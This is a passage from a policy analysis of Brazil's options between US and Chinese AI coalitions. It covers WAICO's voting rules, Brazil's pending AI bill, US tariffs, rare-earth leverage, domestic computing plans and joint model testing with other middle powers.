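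This last reading best fits Brazil's conduct so far, and hedging is a plausible motive. Alignment would look more likely if Brazil ratified quickly and gave Chinese refiners privileged access to its minerals. The seat could also become an obstacle, because a future Brazilian government may want to enter Pax Silica and would have to leave WAICO to do so if Washington adopts the policy in the draft letter.

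### What a vote in WAICO is worth

On paper, WAICO gives its members more influence than Pax Silica does. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council can decide only if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

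If all 38 signatories ratified and had one vote each, the Council would need 26 of them present to vote. With exactly 26 voting, 18 could pass a decision over the objections of the other eight. With all 38 voting, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 countries could block it. Neither China nor Brazil would have a veto, which would make Brazil's seat weaker than the one it has in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Brazil would need up to 12 allies to block a text.

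Members' votes in WAICO matter less if China does most of the organization's work. China proposed WAICO, hosts its headquarters and keeps the official text of its treaty, and it may well pay most of the bills. A Secretariat in Shanghai will probably write the first drafts, and NETmundial's critics had already recognized how much power the editor of a text can have. The members' ministers might meet once a year to discuss documents that Chinese officials have been working on for months.

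Members also know little about what they are joining. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, the researcher Veronika Blablová notes that there is little information on how WAICO works, its funding or its specific projects. She thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body for writing norms, since China talks at least as much about development and innovation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres. It will provide them through groups such as the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, so Brazilians could presumably get some without WAICO.

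Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC in São Paulo state, told Agência Brasil that Brazil would gain little from cooperating with China until it built its own infrastructure. If he received R$10 million for AI research, he said, he would have to spend half of it on storage contracts with foreign companies such as Amazon or China's Huawei. Free AI models do little to reduce those storage costs.

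The best evidence of WAICO's value would be a decision that China disliked, such as one on access to Chinese models. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some leading models, only weeks after Xi launched WAICO with a promise of open technology. Nothing suggests that the Council would have a say in this. If the Council could at least require China to consult members before restricting a model, Brazil's seat would protect something Brazil cares about.

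WAICO might gain some influence over technical standards in time. Zakon.kz reports that the agreement covers common approaches to standardisation and safe development, for civilian purposes only. A test that 38 countries had accepted would be a serious candidate for adoption by ISO. It might also count as an international standard under WTO rules if WAICO were really open to every WTO member, and Guo has said that China would welcome more countries. A Pax Silica test could not easily qualify, because the coalition chooses members based on whether they are trusted.

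Brazil's best chance to improve the terms is probably before it ratifies. China wants large, respected democracies to join because the organisation has few of them, and without them critics can describe it as a Chinese club. Brazil could ask for a deputy head of the Secretariat, published budgets and enough time to study drafts. These administrative details matter because Brazil lost influence in 1968 when others controlled the timetable and the drafts.

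### How exclusion by a coalition differs

A country that one coalition refuses can still turn to the other. This gives Brazil some bargaining power, because each great power has a reason to offer it something, if only to stop it from siding with the rival. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could remove that power, since both would then apply the same conditions. The draft letter also threatens Brazil's bargaining power, by making a country give up one supplier's coalition to enter the other's.

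Coalitions also divide the countries left out of great-power talks. Argentina and Chile now have privileged access to American investment in their lithium, so they have less reason to support Brazil when it complains about US-led coalitions. Mexico faced something similar when Canada got its trade agreement with the United States first. A US-China standard would treat all outsiders roughly alike, so they could object to it together at the UN.

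The remedies also differ. Coalitions can admit new members, so Brazil could apply to Pax Silica if it were willing to accept the political consequences, but no country can become the third great power in AI by applying.

The two kinds of exclusion could also occur together. Washington and Beijing might agree on a test for dangerous models through their dialogue, and each might then ask its own partners to adopt it. The other members of Pax Silica and WAICO would receive the same rule without having helped write it. Brazil could guard against this by asking WAICO's Council to discuss any standard that China negotiates with the United States before China signs it. Beijing might well refuse, but Brazil's Congress would then know more about the organisation before voting on whether to join.

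## Brazil's laws, minerals and computing power

The WAICO treaty is before Brazil's Congress, which has also spent more than three years on a national AI law. The law would let Brazil set conditions for foreign companies that sell AI there. Brazil can also offer minerals and sites for data centres. These assets give Brazil some bargaining power, though some would be much easier to withhold than others.

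### The AI bill

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill, PL 2338, in 2023. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, according to BrazilCham's *Regulatory framework for artificial intelligence passes in Brazil’s Senate* (2025), and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. The bill is still in the Chamber, whose president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote in June 2026 because the committee's report was unfinished. Brasil 247's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* adds that he wanted to talk to the Senate first, since any change by the deputies would send the bill back to the senators. The Chamber did not vote before the October elections. On 27 November the government was still trying to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to R7's *Governo articula projetos para colocar regras no ambiente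 digital* (2026).

The bill may well change. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reports that the deputy in charge of it wants flexible rules that regulators can update often. Deputies are also considering a rival bill, PL 762/2026, which focuses on sectors where a mistake could endanger lives, rights or essential services.

The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk. It bans seven kinds and puts twelve more on a high-risk list that regulators can extend, according to Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024). Exame's *Marco legal para uso da inteligência artificial segue em tramitação* (2025) lists autonomous weapons without human control and software that predicts crimes from personality traits among the banned systems. It lists credit, recruitment, health and public security among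 the high-risk uses, which need human supervision and extra documentation. Most other systems face few requirements. Senators left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, MundoCoop reports.

Brazil's AI bill sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of most systems may choose whether to assess their risks before release, but BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* notes that the assessment remains compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems. Late in the Senate's work, the drafters added duties based on "systemic risk". The definition, quoted in a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados (2025), covers possible harm from general-purpose models that would significantly affect fundamental rights.

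The bill's definition overlaps only partly with AI security standards. A regulator could argue that a model able to shut down a hospital threatens the right to life, but the definition sets no capability level at which testing becomes necessary. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing. If Brazil wants its own definition of a dangerous model before Washington and Beijing publish one, the Chamber could still write it into this bill.

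### What a large market can demand

Brazil has more than 210 million people and ranks third in the world for use of ChatGPT, after the United States and India, according to OpenAI figures cited by Diniz and Redondo (2026) in *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro*. In August 2026 Brazilians were sending it about 215 million messages a day. Many of those users presumably pay nothing, so Brazil's share of OpenAI's revenue is probably smaller than its share of ChatGPT messages.

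The law would affect foreign developers largely through their Brazilian customers. Suppose a bank in Recife uses an American model to help decide who gets a loan. Under the bill, an applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. The bank could not explain the decision without information about the model, so it would look for a developer willing to provide it. Once one developer did, the others would have a reason to do the same.

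The copyright rules would be harder for foreign developers. The Senate's text allows free use of protected works for training only in non-commercial research, journalism and education. Otherwise, the owners can refuse or ask for payment. A developer cannot cheaply retrain a large model for one country, so it would have to pay Brazilian musicians and publishers, withdraw from Brazil, or take the tempting option of arguing that the law does not apply to training done in California.

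Two cases from 2024 suggest that companies usually accept Brazil's conditions. In July, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from the country, and the authority lifted the order in August after the company agreed to inform users better and make it easier to opt out. The Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than five weeks, until the company obeyed the court's orders and paid its fines. In both cases Brazil could cut off something the company valued. The bill's fines, which AlgeriaTech puts at up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, would matter less.

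Foreign firms would also comply more readily because the bill resembles European law. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, a law firm's comparison, finds that both divide AI systems into banned, high-risk and lightly regulated categories. A company that has already prepared for the European rules would have less to do to comply with Brazil's. But Brazil would then mostly be reinforcing European rules, and only access to the Brazilian market would give firms a reason to meet a requirement found only in Brazilian law.

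### Tariffs over digital rules

The United States has already punished Brazil, partly for the way it treats American technology companies. On 15 July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden American commerce. On 15 July 2026 it announced a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods, citing digital trade and electronic payments as well as ethanol, deforestation, corruption and intellectual property.

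An American official told reporters that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered companies to remove political content and suspend accounts (Turan, 2026, *US imposes 25% tariffs on Brazilian imports*). The official also accused Brazil of favouring Pix, the instant payment system that its central bank runs, over American competitors.

The tariff took effect on 22 July 2026. It spared coffee, beef, orange juice and civil aircraft, according to National Law Review's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026), presumably because American shoppers and airlines would have paid more. On 25 November Washington proposed ending the aircraft exemption and imposing a 10% tariff, which would hurt Embraer, though it has no part in the underlying dispute over payments and social media. The proposal would also replace the 25% tariff on sugar imported outside the normal quotas with fixed duties of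 44 to 60 cents per kilogram. Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* reports that comments close on 30 December and a hearing follows on 14 January 2027.

Brazil's government replied that it would "not yield to this type of threat" and mentioned a complaint to the WTO or tariffs of its own. The Chamber's behaviour suggests that the government meant this. Correio Braziliense's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026) reports that on 24 November the deputy steering a bill on competition in digital markets postponed the vote to the following week. The Chamber has since passed the bill, apparently after the new tariff proposal, but the Senate still has to vote. Veja's *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* notes that the bill's revenue thresholds could cover nearly all the big American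 platforms.

The USTR's announcement does not list the AI bill among its complaints, and a trade office would have little reason to list a bill that has not passed. But the bill's copyright rules and its duties on general-purpose models would fall mainly on American companies, and legislators can guess that passing it might bring retaliation. The tariffs therefore reduce the leverage Brazil gets from its market, but do not eliminate it. A company that dislikes a Brazilian rule can now ask Washington for tariffs on Brazilian exports such as sugar, which would cost the company less than leaving Brazil.

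Washington's leverage has limits too. Lewis Lukens, a former American ambassador, pointed out at a conference in São Paulo that the United States runs a trade surplus with Brazil, so it has exports to lose. According to Exame's *A linha vermelha de Trump para os negócios do Brasil* (2026), Brazil's trade with China in 2025 was $171 billion, more than double its $83 billion with the United States. Lukens advised Lula to flatter Trump and promise investments, whether or not they happen.

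### Rare earths in the ground

*Rare earths* are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles, hard disks and cooling fans. According to the US Geological Survey's 2025 figures, Brazil had 21 million tonnes of reserves, nearly a quarter of the world total and second only to China's 44 million. The agency estimated that Brazil mined 20 tonnes in 2024, out of about 390,000 tonnes worldwide. Output should be growing, because the Serra Verde mine in Goiás began commercial production that year. The mine's target of roughly 5,000 tonnes a year would still be little more than 1% of the 2024 world total.

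Rare earths are easier to mine than to process. The metals occur together in the ore and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a refinery has to pass the dissolved material through hundreds of tanks, separating the metals a little more each time. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal, then alloys, then magnets. China does more than 90% of the world's rare-earth refining, according to Estado de Minas.

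China's control of rare-earth processing has given it bargaining power over the United States, because American factories would run out of magnets without Chinese supplies. In 2025 China began requiring export licences for some rare earths and magnets, and within weeks Ford had to stop a factory in Chicago for lack of parts. That October China announced much broader controls. The United States soon agreed to suspend a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the new controls in return.

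No factory would stop if Brazil refused to develop its deposits, because buyers would keep their current suppliers and investors could look for ore in Australia, India or Vietnam. The deposits are useful to Brazil mainly as an offer to buyers who expect to need another source in ten years. Brazil has more leverage with niobium, a metal that strengthens steel. It mines about 90% of the world's supply and processes much of it at home, so an interruption would quickly hurt steelmakers. But the AI industry hardly depends on niobium, and Brazil would lose income by cutting off the supply.

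Lula told business leaders at an event on 25 September that Brazil's minerals should be extracted, transformed and industrialised in the country. He welcomed foreign companies if they worked under Brazilian command and shared their technology. Otherwise, he said, Brazil would become "a mere exporter" again, according to Veja's *Lula defende IA brasileira para sair de disputa entre EUA e China*. In November, the text of an address to ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states, repeated that Brazil would not allow mining without added value, according to The Rio Times' *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat* (2026).

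These conditions apply to every partner, but each would find a different part difficult. Brazil remains an exporter of raw material if the Chinese processing envisaged in Lula's letter to Xi stays in China. But if Chinese companies build refineries in Brazil and teach Brazilians to run them, China gives up some of the control that served it so well in 2025. India, which signed a memorandum with Lula on critical minerals and rare earths, wants its own processing industry and could compete with Brazil for the same refinery.

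The United States has the strongest motive to pay for refining outside China. Molycorp, which ran the main American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. When the US Defense Department backed the mine's current owner in 2025, it guaranteed a minimum price for the two main magnet metals. Brazil should ask for similar protection for a refinery in Goiás, because Chinese producers could otherwise ruin it by selling cheaply for a few years. But the two governments are some way from such a deal. In November Brazil complained that it was still waiting for the terms of reference, promised in August, for a possible trade agreement.

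### A Brazilian AI

Lula told the same audience in September that Brazil needed its own data centre, because he did not want to have to choose between Chinese and American AI. "I want one of our own," he said. He thought Brazil could compete with both countries if it wanted to, and promised heavy investment in education.

The money available falls far short of that ambition. The national AI plan, which the government presented in July 2024, totals R$23 billion up to 2028, or about $4 billion at November's exchange rate. This is the amount announced, not the amount spent, and much of it is credit for companies. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion over four years, more than 120 times as much. That figure was also a target, but even a tenth of it would far exceed Brazil's plan.

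Foreign companies plan to spend more on computing in Brazil than the government does. TikTok has put its investment in the Ceará data centre at more than R$200 billion, nearly nine times the national plan. Brazil can bargain over such projects because it controls the land, the grid connections and the taxes. In September 2025 the government introduced a scheme that offered companies tax breaks if they reserved 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market. That would let universities and start-ups rent chips, though not control the machines. A Chinese-owned data centre may also provoke Washington. Lukens thinks Trump objects much more to Chinese control of ports, airports and communications in Brazil than to trade with China, and Trump may see such a data centre as part of communications.

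In his letter to Xi, Lula proposed joint work on open-source AI, which is a cheaper way to get a Brazilian model. In 2023 researchers at Maritaca AI, a Campinas company, took two existing open models and trained them further on Portuguese text. This used 3% or less of the original training's computing, and the models got markedly better at Portuguese exams. A Brazilian team could do the same with a current Chinese model and add court rulings or medical records. The team would learn a good deal and could keep the result, but the model's underlying abilities would still come from developers in Hangzhou or Beijing. Brazilians would learn much more if the cooperation gave them a part in the original training.

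Brazil could gain influence over technical standards for even less money. Officials at its industry ministry want the country to take an active role in developing international AI standards, according to Digital Watch's *Brazil links AI and technical standards in competitiveness push*, but so far they have only stated that intention. Acting on it would mean sending the same few engineers to committee meetings for years, with laboratory results to support the wording they propose. Brazil could sensibly start with a test of how well a model's safeguards work in Portuguese, since American and Chinese delegations have little reason to write one.

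### Pooling with other middle powers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that a group of them can keep a real choice of technology. The first claim is hard to dispute when Brazil's plan is compared with Stargate. Whether a group can keep that choice depends on what its members share.

Pooling money to build a frontier model looks least promising. If 20 countries each contributed as much as Brazil's whole AI plan, they would have about $80 billion, less than a sixth of Stargate's target. They would also have to decide where to put the chips. A Brazilian-owned site would need an American licence, while the UAE already has better terms, so the most practical host might be the country with the closest ties to Washington. In that case, Brazil would depend on two foreign governments instead of one.

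Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for a more modest approach, in which countries form small partnerships and each member contributes what the others lack. Rare earth producers and buyers have already done this. After China cut off supplies to Japan in 2010, a Japanese state agency and a trading company lent $250 million to Lynas, an Australian miner that was building a refinery in Malaysia. Lynas became the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China. Japan had money and needed magnets, Australia had ore, and Malaysia provided the site. Brazil could try a similar partnership with Japanese or South Korean buyers, who might accept a refinery in Brazil more easily than China would.

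The partnership worked because the three countries wanted different things, whereas middle powers often want the same things in AI. Brazil, India and Malaysia compete for data centres, and each would like to be first in line for American chips. Chatham House observes that middle powers do not seek alliances with one another to pool resources against the two leaders. It presents the UAE's partnership in Stargate as a strategic choice made from strength. A government with that option has little reason to share its chips with Brazil.

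Security ties further divide the middle powers. Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on American protection and would hesitate to build a common system on Chinese open models, which are the obvious starting point for Brazil. Washington may also object to the middle powers cooperating. In July it complained, among other things, that Brazil gave India and Mexico tariff preferences that it denied to American exporters.

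Testing is probably the best thing for middle powers to pool. A laboratory that tests other people's models needs far fewer chips than one that trains its own, and Britain runs a leading testing laboratory for tens of millions of pounds a year. Brazil could supply Portuguese-speaking testers and cases from its banks and hospitals, and Canada or Singapore could contribute experience in evaluation. The members would still disagree about what to regulate, but they could all use the same test results. Developers might refuse to give the group early access to their models, but refusing would be harder if Brazil, Indonesia and the others made the tests a condition of selling to their governments. Each government would have to keep that condition even if a company offered it a data centre in return for dropping it.
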